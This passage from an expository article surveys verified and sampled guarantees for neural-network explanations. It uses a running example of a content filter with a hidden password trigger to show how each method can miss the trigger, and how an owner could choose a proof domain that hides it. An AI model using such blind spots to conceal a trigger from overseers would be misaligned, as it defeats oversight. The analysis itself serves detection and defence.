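The 100% follows from the method, which never frees a feature without a proof. The table shows how rarely an explanation that looks sufficient under sampling holds up against a search for the worst case. It doesn't show that Anchors fails at its own task, because Anchors is designed for a lower standard, that the prediction should survive most random changes.

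The verified explanations also cover very little. They allow each free pixel value to change by at most 0.01 on MNIST and GTSRB, and by 0.001 on CIFAR-10, where the network was too fragile for a larger change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. The CIFAR-10 guarantee would then cover no stored image except the original, just as the small ball around message A contains no other message. Even so, the average explanation still included 308 of the 1,024 pixels when the time ran out.

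### The largest networks so far

Running a verifier to the end is feasible only on tiny networks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that earlier work could compute truly minimal explanations only for networks with at most 20 to 60 ReLU units. For larger networks, researchers stop each verifier call after a set time and keep the feature if there is no answer. The explanation remains sufficient, but nobody knows how many of its features are unnecessary.

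De Palma and colleagues worked with an image classifier that has about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters, which appears to be the largest network with verified explanations as of late 2026. Language models with billions of parameters are far too large for such verification. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard method took about four hours per MNIST image and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image, and produced explanations of 452 and 731 features, respectively. It found no counterexamples, so it kept all of those features only because the verifier timed out.

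Their alternative sorts the features into those the verifier has proved safe to free, those that produced a counterexample, and those it couldn't decide. Undecided features also vary in later calls, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The time fell to about 75 minutes for an MNIST image and 110 minutes for a CIFAR-10 image. The MNIST explanations were slightly larger, at 457 pixels, but 207 of those pixels now came with a counterexample. These figures are averages over only three images.

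De Palma and colleagues treat the features with counterexamples as more important. That seems plausible, but the proof doesn't establish it. Each counterexample may also change undecided features, and the verifier hasn't ruled out that those changes alone could flip the prediction.

Deeper networks are also harder to handle, because bounds get looser from layer to layer. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes them manageable by fixing neuron activations. *FAME* produced explanations for a small residual network, a design with connections that skip layers, on which exact tools ran out of time or memory. It took about 32 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a powerful graphics processor. It reports an average of 476 freed pixels after the repeated batches but only 241 for the full procedure, which should free at least as many, perhaps because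 the two averages cover different images. By either figure, the explanations kept more than half of the pixels on average.

### Smallest explanations and additive models

Finding a smallest explanation is harder than finding a minimal one. It requires deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features preserves the prediction for every setting of the others. The number of candidate sets grows exponentially, and checking each one takes a difficult verifier call. For general networks, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which under standard assumptions rules out any method that needs only a polynomial number of verifier calls.

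Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, avoid the difficulty by choosing a simpler kind of model. A neural additive model computes

$$F(x) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i),$$

where each $f_i$ is a small network that reads only one feature. In the simplest case, the model says yes if $F(x)$ is at least 0. Let $\Delta_i$ be the most that changing feature $i$ can lower the score within the domain. A set $S$ is sufficient for a yes exactly when the $\Delta_i$ of all the features outside it add up to no more than $F(x)$. The smallest explanation therefore comes from freeing the features with the smallest $\Delta_i$ first, until the next one would exceed the margin. The verifier only has to bound each $\Delta_i$ closely enough to put the features in order. A binary search then finds the cut-off point.

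The content filter can take this form. Suppose words 1 to 3 add 1 each, word 8 subtracts 3, $b$ is −1.5, and the filter blocks any message that scores at least 0. Message A scores 1.5. Removing any of its three words lowers the score by 1, and adding the password lowers it by 3. Words 4 to 7 and one of words 1 to 3 can therefore be freed, which leaves two words and the password's absence, as before. But an overseer with this model would hardly need the explanation, because a plot of the function for word 8 shows the −3 directly, even without a blocked message to explain.

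On tables of medical and credit data, the smallest explanations averaged about 4 to 6 features. The greedy method, which guarantees only minimality, needed 12 to 17 when it took the features in their listed order. Finding the smallest explanations was faster on two of the three datasets and slower on the third. The researchers then replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples of each function. The resulting explanations were shorter and took only seconds to find. But sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, and on the two datasets tested, only 31% and 25% of the explanations were sufficient.

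Additive models ignore interactions between features, which can make them less accurate. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow functions that take several features as input. They prove that finding a smallest explanation then becomes as hard as for general networks, even if each function takes at most a fixed number of features. The problem is manageable again if the interactions overlap only a little.

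Another option is a stricter definition of sufficiency, which lets each function use its own copy of a shared feature. Suppose one function reads features 1 and 2, another reads features 2 and 3, and only feature 2 can vary. If feature 2 is 0, the functions return −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they return 3 and −2. The total is 1 in both cases, so features 1 and 3 are sufficient. With separate copies, both functions could return −2, for a total of −4, so the set fails the stricter test. Any set that passes is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a smaller sufficient set may exist.

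### A proof against one named mistake

The proofs so far protect a prediction against a change to any other class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that some mistakes matter much more than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a 60 kph speed limit is in more danger than one that mistakes it for a "no passing" sign. But if "no passing" is the class the network most easily confuses with "stop", an ordinary proof may depend mostly on that less dangerous mistake.

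The ViTaX method has the user name the dangerous class, then ranks the pixels by how sensitive the network is to them in the direction of that class. Starting from the top of the ranking, it looks for the longest list of pixels for which a verifier can prove that changing them all by up to $\varepsilon$, with the others fixed, can't raise the dangerous class's score above the correct one's. Binary search keeps the number of verifier calls low, at about ten for an image with 1,024 pixels. In an example with 16 pixels, ViTaX tries the top 16 and the top 8 without success, succeeds with the top 4, and then settles on the top 5.

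Unlike a sufficient explanation, ViTaX highlights the pixels that can change, and the pixels it leaves out together prevent a switch to the dangerous class. Readers used to ordinary explanations could easily misread the picture. The guarantee is also narrower than the paper's statement that the classification "persists", because the test compares only two classes. The stop sign could still be classified as a "no passing" sign. This kind of proof suits an overseer who already knows which mistake would be disastrous, but it is little help in finding faults nobody has thought of.

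### Long lists and rival explanations

A list of several hundred pixels is hard to learn from, and its length depends heavily on the radius. When Bassan and colleagues raised the radius on MNIST from 0.007 to 0.012, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219. If a prediction is stable throughout the ball, the explanation is empty, and *FAME* leaves such images out of its averages. An explanation for a small ball therefore mainly shows which pixels must stay fixed to keep the prediction from changing within the ball. It doesn't show everything the decision depends on.

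Larger domains make the lists even longer. Elsaleh and colleagues let the free features take any value, and their explanations for 70 traffic-sign images averaged 844 features when time ran out. Similarly, a spam filter's explanation for a blocked message could include the absence of every word in its 50,000-word vocabulary that might help tip the decision, and a password would be one entry among thousands.

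Such a list can be shortened to the features that belong to every sufficient explanation. A feature belongs to all of them exactly when freeing it alone can change the prediction. On message A, only word 8 passes this test, because freeing any one of words 1 to 3 leaves the prediction unchanged. An overseer could find a one-word password without a verifier by adding each word of the vocabulary in turn to a blocked message. If the password consisted of two words that work only together, neither word's absence would pass the test, and each minimal explanation would include the absence of just one of them.

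Minimal explanations also depend on the order in which the algorithm frees the features. On MNIST, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm started with the pixels to which the network is least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the image in order. The order can also determine whether an explanation includes a trigger. Suppose a message contains the password but none of words 1 to 3. Over the whole domain, the password alone is sufficient for the filter to allow the message, but so is the absence of words 1 and 2. If the algorithm frees word 8, the password, first, the explanation will leave it out.

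This gives whoever supplies the explanation some choice. For message B, the filter's owner has no choice if the proof has to cover the whole domain, because the password alone is the only minimal explanation. But an owner who can also choose the domain could pick a ball of radius 0.4 and supply an empty explanation with a valid proof.

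## Certificates that adding features does not change the prediction

A proof of sufficiency has to cover every value that the free features might take, and verifiers can do this only for small networks. Stability is a more limited property that researchers can certify for much larger ones. Each feature outside the explanation is either visible, with its input value, or masked, which here means set to zero. An explanation is stable if revealing any combination of the masked features leaves the model's prediction unchanged.

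Many explanations fail this test. In an example from Xue and colleagues, a classifier labels a whole photograph "goldfish" with 98.7% confidence, and gives the same label with 95.9% confidence when only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest is visible. Revealing one more patch changes the label to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, with 55.1% confidence. The prediction can therefore change and then change back as more of the image appears.

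### Revealing and hiding

Let $x_S$ be the input $x$ with only the features in $S$ visible. The explanation $S$ is stable for a classifier $f$ if

$$f(x_T) = f(x_S) \quad \text{for every } T \supseteq S .$$

Xue and colleagues divide each image into 64 patches. Selecting 16 of them leaves 48 to reveal or hide, which gives about 280 trillion combinations. That is too many to check individually, so they certify two weaker forms of stability. An explanation is incrementally stable with radius $r$ if revealing up to $r$ further features never changes the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius $r$ if hiding up to $r$ unselected features from the full input never changes the prediction. If both radii are at least half the number of unselected features, the two guarantees together cover every combination, so the explanation is fully stable.

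The user also has to check that the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone as from the full input, a property called consistency. This takes only two runs of the model. An explanation that fails this check could still be stable, but for a different label than the one the model predicts from the full input.

### A bound from random masking

An ordinary network's output can change sharply when one patch appears, so Xue and colleagues build a classifier whose output can't change as sharply. It averages the network's class scores over randomly masked copies of the input, as described earlier, a method they call multiplicative smoothing. Each feature stays visible in a copy with probability $\lambda$, the keep-rate, and the averaged class scores lie between 0 and 1.

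Suppose two versions of an input differ only in whether $d$ features are visible, and the same random masks are applied to both. The original classifier receives different inputs only when a mask keeps at least one of those $d$ features, which happens with probability at most $\lambda d$. Otherwise, both versions get the same score. Since the score can change by at most 1, the average score over masks changes by at most $\lambda d$. The smoothed classifier is therefore $\lambda$-Lipschitz in the mask that sets which features are visible.

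Revealing $d$ features can therefore lower the leading class's score by at most $\lambda d$ and raise the runner-up's by at most the same amount. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two scores, the label is safe up to a radius of

$$r = \frac{p_A - p_B}{2\lambda} .$$

The incremental radius uses the scores from the explanation alone, and the decremental radius uses those from the full input.

Suppose the leading class scores 0.85 and the runner-up 0.05, a gap of 0.8, with $\lambda = 1/8$. The formula gives 3.2, so the radius is 3. In the worst case, three added features lower the leading score by 3/8 to 0.475 and raise the runner-up's by 3/8 to 0.425, so the leading class stays ahead. A fourth could bring the scores to 0.35 and 0.55, which would change the prediction.

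The gap between two scores can't exceed 1, so no radius can exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, however confident the classifier is. The limit is 4 features at a keep-rate of $\lambda = 1/8$ and 1 feature at $\lambda = 1/2$. With a keep-rate above $1/2$, the method can't certify even one added feature. To certify more additions, the user has to hide more of the input in every run.

If the random masks treated each feature independently, computing the exact average would take $2^n$ runs for $n$ features. The proof only requires each feature to be kept at the right rate, so whether one feature is kept can depend on whether others are. Xue and colleagues give every feature a position on a circle with 64 places and rotate the circle one place at a time. A feature is visible while its position lies in a window covering a share $\lambda$ of the circle. This produces 64 masks. At $\lambda = 1/8$, each feature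 is visible in exactly 8 of them, so revealing one feature can affect only 8 of the 64 runs. The certificate has no sampling error, unlike those for attribution maps. Gaussian noise would not work here because adding it to a mask can partly reveal features the mask should hide.

### A guarantee for a different model

The certified radii were small. Xue and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet images on a Vision Transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used the top quarter of features ranked by SHAP as each explanation. According to their research blog, DebugML, at $\lambda = 1/8$ about 20% of the explanations were consistent and had an incremental radius of at least 1% of the image. One patch is 1.6% of the image, so at most about a fifth of the explanations had a guarantee that covered adding even one patch. Decremental radii were larger, because the classifier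 is more confident when it receives more of the image.

The true radii may be much larger than the certified ones. When the researchers searched 250 images for additions that would change the label, they often found none until the additions covered as much as half of the image, though the search could have missed smaller ones.

Heavy masking also makes the classifier less accurate. An early draft by Jin and colleagues gives figures for a Vision Transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images and for RoBERTa, a language model, on tweets that express one of four emotions.

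| Keep-rate λ | Largest possible radius | Vision Transformer accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | 0 | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 1/2 | 1 | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 1/4 | 2 | 66.3% | 39.8% |

RoBERTa loses more than half of its accuracy when the guarantee covers at most two added words. Xue and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy for transformers as small, but they first fine-tuned each network on masked inputs. Their guarantee therefore applies to the retrained model with averaged outputs, not to the original model. They found a larger loss of accuracy for ResNet50, an older kind of image network.

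A smoothed model can contradict the original, as the content filter shows. The filter blocks message A, which contains words 1, 2 and 3. With $\lambda = 1/8$ and no retraining, random masking leaves at least two of those words visible only 4.3% of the time. The smoothed filter's "block" score is therefore 0.043, and it allows the message. The gap between its "allow" and "block" scores is 0.91, so the formula certifies that hiding up to three words won't change this prediction. The certificate is valid for the smoothed filter, but the original filter makes the opposite prediction. At any keep-rate below 1/2, the smoothed filter blocks no messages.

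### The stability rate

Jin and colleagues test the unsmoothed classifier to estimate an explanation's stability rate, $\tau_r$, which is the share of all sets of up to $r$ further features that can be added without changing the prediction. They call this soft stability. When the rate is exactly 1, the explanation is incrementally stable with radius $r$, which they call hard stability.

The sampling algorithm works with any classifier and any attribution method:

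1. Choose at random, with equal probability, one of the sets of up to $r$ unselected features.
2. Reveal those features along with the explanation and run the classifier.
3. Repeat this $N$ times and record the share of runs that give the same label as the explanation alone.

To come within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the user needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

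runs. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ this is 150. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of features, so the method is practical for networks that no verifier could handle. Precision is expensive, however. Reducing the error from 10 percentage points to 1 raises the number of runs to about 15,000.

The stability rate can reveal differences that a person looking at the explanations would miss. DebugML shows LIME and SHAP explanations of one photograph that select mostly the same patches. With up to two patches added, LIME's explanation has a stability rate of 37% and SHAP's has 76%. In another photograph, LIME's patches are enough for the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but adding three more changes the label to "coral reef".

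### LIME and SHAP against gradient methods

Jin and colleagues compared attribution methods on 2,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 196 patches, and on 10,653 texts from TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks. They used a Vision Transformer and two ResNets for the images and RoBERTa for the tweets. They took the top 25% of features from each method and ran the classifier on 150 sampled additions of other features.

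On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates. Integrated Gradients and MFABA, another gradient-based method, came next, and all four did better than a random selection of patches. On tweets, the methods had similar rates. The certificates from multiplicative smoothing differed little between methods on either kind of data, because the radii were so small. For RoBERTa, those certificates were about as good as the sampled ones when only a few words were added, but this required a keep-rate of 1/8.

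Xue and colleagues had earlier ranked methods differently, by the number of features an explanation needed. They added features in the order of each method's scores until the explanation was consistent and had incremental and decremental radii of at least 1. SHAP tended to need the fewest features and plain gradients the most, though many of the differences were small.

LIME and SHAP may do better on images partly because they compute their scores by hiding parts of the input and running the model on what remains, as the stability test also does. Gradient methods don't use masked inputs. A higher stability rate therefore shows that an explanation holds up better under masking, but the explanation may not be a better account of how the model treats complete images. A later section covers the distortions that masking can cause.

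Jin and colleagues plot rates for radii up to 100, meaning up to 100 added patches, out of 147 available. Most sets of up to 100 patches have close to 74 members, because there are far more sets of that size than of any much smaller or larger size. The rate at radius 100 therefore describes what happens when about half of the hidden image appears at once. It gives almost no information about adding one or two patches, and an explanation could have a high rate at a large radius and a low one at a small radius. Jin and colleagues mention a stricter alternative, which is to compute a separate rate for each number of added features and report the lowest.

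### One bad patch among 147

Jin and colleagues also offer a sampled certificate for hard stability. If all $N$ sampled additions preserve the prediction, with

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

then the user can conclude, with confidence $1-\delta$, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all additions change it. Setting both numbers to 5% requires 59 runs. Although the theorem's title refers to certifying hard stability, its conclusion leaves room for a small share of failures, while hard stability allows none.

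The stability rate can be high even when adding one particular feature always changes the prediction. Suppose an image has 196 patches, the explanation contains 49 of them, and one of the other 147 flips the prediction whenever it is added. There are 529,544 ways to add up to three patches, counting the choice to add none, and 10,732 of them, or about 2%, include the patch that flips the prediction. The true stability rate is therefore about 98%.

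The chance that 59 random additions all miss the patch is $0.98^{59}$, or about 30%. The user then sees no failures and gets a certificate, even though adding that one patch can change the prediction. The certificate is still correct, because a failure rate of 2% is below the permitted 5%. With the 150 runs that Jin and colleagues used in their experiments, the chance of missing the patch falls to about 5%.

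Revealing each of the 147 patches on its own makes better use of model runs than sampling. It takes 147 runs and shows with certainty whether the explanation is stable at radius 1. Sampling sets of up to three patches takes the same number of runs to have only a 95% chance of including the one that changes the prediction. Testing every pair as well brings the total to 10,878 runs, which is feasible for a few important decisions. Covering radius 3 takes more than half a million. An overseer who worries about deliberate manipulation could test all single features first, then as many pairs as compute allows, and use sampling only for larger additions.

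Sampling is more useful when many different additions cause failures, or when the additions are large. At radius 100, the bad patch would appear in about half of the samples, so ten samples would almost certainly include it at least once. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical, don't protect against an adversary, and may be insufficient where the stakes are high.

### Mild smoothing

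The sampling algorithm doesn't need a smoothed classifier, but Jin and colleagues found that a little smoothing often raises the stability rate. They tested 200 images and 200 longer tweets with randomly selected explanations, using keep-rates of at least 1/2. Most of these keep-rates are too high for multiplicative smoothing to certify anything. The stability rate improved most for the two ResNets, followed by RoBERTa and then the Vision Transformer, and the gains were larger when few features were added. According to the early draft, the rate doesn't always rise as the smoothing gets stronger.

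Their explanation for the improvement relies on writing a classifier's score as a sum of terms, one for each group of features, where each term counts only when the whole group is visible. Any score that depends only on which features are visible can be written this way. For the content filter on message A, each pair from words 1 to 3 adds 1 to the "block" score, and the group of all three subtracts 2. The total is 1 when two of the words are visible, and 3 − 2 = 1 when all three are.

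Random masking with keep-rate $\lambda$ leaves a group of $k$ features fully visible with probability $\lambda^k$, so smoothing multiplies that group's term by $\lambda^k$. When $\lambda = 0.8$, a term for one feature keeps 80% of its size and a term for ten features keeps about 11%. Smoothing therefore mostly removes interactions in which a newly revealed feature matters only in combination with many others.

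From this, Jin and colleagues derive an upper limit on the share of additions that change the prediction, and prove that smoothing multiplies the limit by at most $\lambda$. Their derivation leaves out groups that mix selected and added features, so the limit can be too low. If only word 1 of message A is selected, adding word 2 changes the filter's decision from "allow" to "block". But the formula gives a limit of zero for one added word, because it omits the term for words 1 and 2 together, which causes the change. Including the mixed groups corrects the limit, and smoothing still multiplies it by at most $\lambda$.

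The repaired theorem doesn't guarantee that smoothing helps, because it assumes that the score stays equally far from the point where the label changes, and smoothing can bring it closer. Suppose words 1 and 2 of message A are the explanation. The original filter blocks the message when they are visible, with or without word 3. At a keep-rate of 0.6, the smoothed "block" score is 0.36 with words 1 and 2 visible and 0.65 with all three. Revealing word 3 therefore changes the smoothed model's decision from "allow" to "block", and the stability rate for one added feature falls from 100% to 86%. An overseer should measure a smoothed model's stability rate directly.

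### The password behind the mask

Full stability is a useful requirement when a message contains the password, word 8. The filter allows message B, which has words 1 to 3 and the password. The password alone is a stable explanation, because the filter allows the message whichever other words appear. No explanation without the password can be stable, because adding whichever of words 1 to 3 are missing would make the filter block the message, and then adding the password would make the filter allow it.

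An explanation can meet weaker requirements without including the password. An empty explanation of message B is consistent, because the filter allows an empty message, and it has an incremental radius of 1, because no single word can cause a block. Only 3 of the 37 possible additions of up to two words change the decision, so the stability rate is 92%.

On message A, the explanation consisting of words 1 and 2 is stable at every radius, with a stability rate of exactly 100%. The six unselected entries can be revealed or hidden in 64 ways, but these produce only two messages, one with words 1 and 2 and one with words 1, 2 and 3, and the filter blocks both. Masking can only remove or restore words that are already in the message, so it never adds the password, which message A doesn't contain. Similarly, with images, the test reveals patches of the original photograph and never adds a new object.

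## Guarantees that hold with high probability

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a random sample's average is likely to be from the true average, so it gives the number of runs needed to estimate a stability rate. It also applies to Shapley values, because a Shapley value is an average over all the orders in which the features could be added.

### Sampling orders of arrival

To estimate Shapley values, a program draws $T$ random orders of the features. For each order, it starts from the baseline, switches the features to their real values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. The average change in output from switching a feature is the estimate of its Shapley value.

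If the output lies between 0 and 1, every change lies between −1 and 1, an interval of width 2. For $T$ independent numbers from an interval of width $w$, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average is off by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2/w^2}$, which here is $2e^{-T\varepsilon^2/2}$. With $n$ features there are $n$ chances of a bad estimate, so the probability that at least one is off by $\varepsilon$ is at most $n$ times as large. To keep it below $\delta$, the user needs

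$$T \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

*Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied Hoeffding's inequality to sampled Shapley values. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) used the version that covers many values at once to measure how much each training example is worth.

For an image with 196 patches, keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires sampling 7,174 orders of the patches. Each order needs about 196 runs of the model, or 1.4 million in total. The guarantee is still weak, because if the 196 scores add up to 1, the average score is about 0.005, a tenth of the permitted error. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 100 times as many runs.

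### Sampling subsets instead

Leverage SHAP, the method of Musco and Witter, uses each run to improve the estimates for all the features at once. It relies on the fact that Shapley values also solve a regression problem. Imagine running the model on every subset of the features except the empty and full ones, then looking for one number per feature such that the numbers in each subset add up, as nearly as possible, to the change in output that the subset causes. The numbers must also add up to the total change from the baseline to the real input. If a subset of size $s$ has weight

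$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

the numbers with the smallest weighted squared error are exactly the Shapley values.

There are $2^n-2$ such subsets, so Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a random sample, choosing subsets in proportion to these weights. Musco and Witter instead choose them by leverage score, a standard measure of how strongly one data point can influence a fit. They prove that a subset of size $s$ has a leverage score of $1/\binom{n}{s}$. The scores for each size therefore add up to the same total, so the program can pick a size at random and then a random subset of that size. With 196 features, about 1% of the samples have exactly one feature present or exactly one missing, compared with 17% under Kernel SHAP's weights.

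Up to a constant factor, $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\varepsilon\delta)$ runs are enough for the squared error of the fit to be at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum, with probability $1-\delta$. The estimate $\tilde\phi$ then satisfies

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ grows with the amount by which even the best additive formula misses the model's outputs. It is 0 for a purely additive model. For the content filter on message A, with an empty baseline, it is 1.6. Calculating $\gamma$ requires the exact Shapley values, though, and the theorem leaves the constant factor open. It shows that the cost grows only slightly faster than the number of features, but unlike the Hoeffding bound it gives no number of runs for a chosen error.

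Musco and Witter tested the method on eight datasets, using tree-based models because their exact scores can be computed quickly. The method's error was roughly half that of the best available version of Kernel SHAP. On the hardest dataset, with ten runs per feature, the median squared error was 0.9% of the squared size of the true scores, compared with 1.6% for that version of Kernel SHAP. The program used in these experiments fixes how many subsets of each size it draws. The proof doesn't strictly cover this variant, but Musco and Witter expect the guarantee to hold for it too.

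### Testing the ranking

Readers of attributions often look only at the top few features, which can change from run to run. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.944 between two runs of LIME on the same inputs. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests of whether the observed order is the true one or due to sampling error.

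The test treats each score as the true value plus a normally distributed error of known size. The top feature may have come first partly by luck, so the test calculates how surprising its lead would be given that it came first. When the runner-up is the closest rival, an error rate of 5% requires the gap between the top two scores to exceed 1.96 times the standard error of the gap. Suppose the scores are 0.30 and 0.20, each with a standard error of 0.05. The gap is 1.4 standard errors, so the test can't confirm the top feature. With four times as many samples and the same scores, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors, and the test would confirm it. The procedure then tests second place and each later rank in the same way until a test fails. With probability at least 95%, all the ranks it has confirmed are correct.

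Adding samples until the test passes would break this guarantee, because each repeated test is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker's StableSHAP algorithm therefore discards the samples for both features after a failed comparison and draws new ones. A slower algorithm uses a stricter test that stays valid no matter when sampling stops.

In experiments on neural networks trained on five datasets with 12 to 30 features, each test was repeated 50 times on each of 30 inputs per dataset, and the share of repeats with a wrongly confirmed ranking never exceeded the permitted rate. This held even for Kernel SHAP, whose scores lack the full independence that the theory requires. But the tests often confirmed very little. On a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, at an error rate of 5%, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. More sampling can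 fix this unless features are tied. On message A, words 1 to 3 all have a Shapley value of 1/3, so no valid test can rank one above the others, though it can confirm that they are the top three.

### An exact score with the wrong baseline

The error bounds and ranking tests all compare an estimate with the exact Shapley values, and those depend on the baseline. Musco and Witter take the baseline as given. On message A, the password (word 8) has an exact value of 0 with an empty baseline and 1/2 with a baseline that contains only the password. Now suppose the baseline is random, containing the password half the time and the other words never. The password's value is then the average of the two:

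$$\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14 .$$

Words 1 to 3 each fall from 1/3 to the average of 1/3 and 1/6, which is also 1/4. The password therefore goes from no credit to a tie with those three words for the most credit. Neither result contains any estimation error, so more sampling cannot help an overseer choose between them.

If only one baseline in a million contains the password, an estimate of exactly zero easily meets an error bound of 0.05. Meeting that bound for the filter's eight features with 95% confidence takes 4,615 orders. If each order uses a fresh baseline, the chance that any of these baselines contains the password is less than 0.5%.

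### Sufficient for most completions

Sampling can also relax exact sufficiency, so that the selected features fix the prediction for most values of the others instead of all. A set $S$ is probabilistically sufficient for the prediction $f(x)$ if

$$\Pr_{z\sim D}\bigl[f(z)\ne f(x)\,\big|\,z_S=x_S\bigr]\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $D$ is now a probability distribution over inputs. Researchers call $S$ a δ-relevant set, with $\delta=1-\varepsilon$. As *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) points out, exact sufficiency is the case $\delta=1$. Unlike a stability rate, this probability covers completions with values that don't occur in the original input.

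Explanations can be shorter if they only have to hold with high probability. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of an approved loan. An exact explanation might list six conditions, including the applicant's income, debts, citizenship and employment. A probabilistic explanation might list only income and debts, if 98% of the applicants who match on those two would also be approved.

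The distribution determines whether such an explanation can include a trigger. Much of the theory assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely. For message A, half of the completions then contain the password, so words 1 and 2 alone have an error of 50%, and any set with a lower error must include the password's absence. If only one in a million real messages containing words 1 and 2 also contains the password, those two words have an error of one in a million, and the explanation omits the password. The explanation would omit a longer password even under the uniform distribution. If the filter required ten particular words, only one completion in 1,024 would contain them all.

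Fixing more features can also make a set lose probabilistic sufficiency, which cannot happen with exact sufficiency. For example, the filter allows a message that contains only word 1. With no features fixed, it allows 75% of uniformly random messages, but with word 1 fixed as present, it allows only 62.5%. *MiSS* (2026), which uses sampled sufficiency to explain classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, assumes that adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. This assumption fails for a model like the filter, and a search that relies on it can wrongly label an explanation as minimal.

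### Finding probabilistic explanations

Finding a smallest set is very hard, because even checking one candidate requires computing what share of a huge number of completions change the prediction. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) describes the problem as NP<sup>PP</sup>-hard and gives a fast method for decision trees that uses a relaxed definition. For neural networks, Koriche and colleagues report that even approximating the smallest size is intractable.

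Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, avoid these results by settling for a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm succeeds on most inputs instead of all, and they compare the length of an explanation with the average size of the model's smallest exact explanations across inputs, instead of with the size of the smallest one for that input. For the content filter, this average is 1.75 features.

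The algorithm approximates the model with a decision tree, which tests one feature at a time. The tests along an input's path form its explanation. A full tree could be too large to build, so the algorithm computes only the path for the given input. At each step, it picks the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's output least sensitive to random flips of the others. It then checks the finished explanation by randomly filling in the remaining features, and reports a failure if the error is too high.

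With a small amount of random flipping, the algorithm would check for the filter's password first, whatever the message. This is encouraging, but it depends on the theorem's assumption that inputs are uniformly random, so that half of them contain the password. With the ten-word password, the algorithm would not check for any of the ten words first.

Sampling can also check explanations built from ordinary attributions. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) does this for a neural network that plans delivery routes. The program adds customers to the explanation in order of their attribution scores. After each addition, it makes 70 slightly altered copies of the problem and counts how often the network makes the same choice whether the customers outside the explanation are masked or visible. It stops when the choices match in at least 80% of the copies.

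Because the program may try up to 25 explanations, Afifi divides the permitted failure probability of 20% by 25 (a Bonferroni correction), which raises the number of copies from 29 to 70. The program found explanations for 40 of 64 decisions, averaging five customers out of 50. Using 70 copies only guarantees that the observed share is within 20 percentage points of the true one. An observed share of 80% therefore proves only that the true share is at least 60%, below the 80% target. Proving 80% with the same bound would require all 70 copies to agree.

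Koriche and colleagues extend the approach to explanations with signed weights. If an applicant gets an interest rate of 8%, the explanation might be that low debts took off 3 points and a short credit history added 11. The error they want to bound is hard to estimate by sampling, because it concerns only inputs on which the weighted features give the same total. They prove that it is at most $(1+e^{-\sigma})^k$ times the ordinary error of the linear formula, where $k$ is the number of features in the explanation and $\sigma$ controls how close the random copies stay to the original input. With five features, the factor is about 1.3 if each feature has a 5% chance of flipping, but 32 if the copies are uniformly random.

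### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) train a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of proof system in theoretical computer science. Arthur is a classifier that receives only a few features of an input and either names a class or answers "Don't know!". A program called Merlin selects features that should lead Arthur to the correct class, while an adversarial program called Morgana selects features that should lead it to a wrong one. Arthur receives no information about which program selected the features.

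Without Morgana, training could produce a secret code. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and pictures of both contain sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch is evidence of the class. Morgana can exploit this by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then does better by answering "Don't know!" to both patches, and Merlin has to send features that distinguish the classes.

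The guarantee concerns precision. Take the features that Merlin selects from one input, and draw another input at random from those that contain the same features. Precision is the average probability that both inputs have the same class. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Merlin fails to get the correct answer and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana gets a wrong one, each for the class where it is higher. If the two classes are equally common,

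$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}.$$

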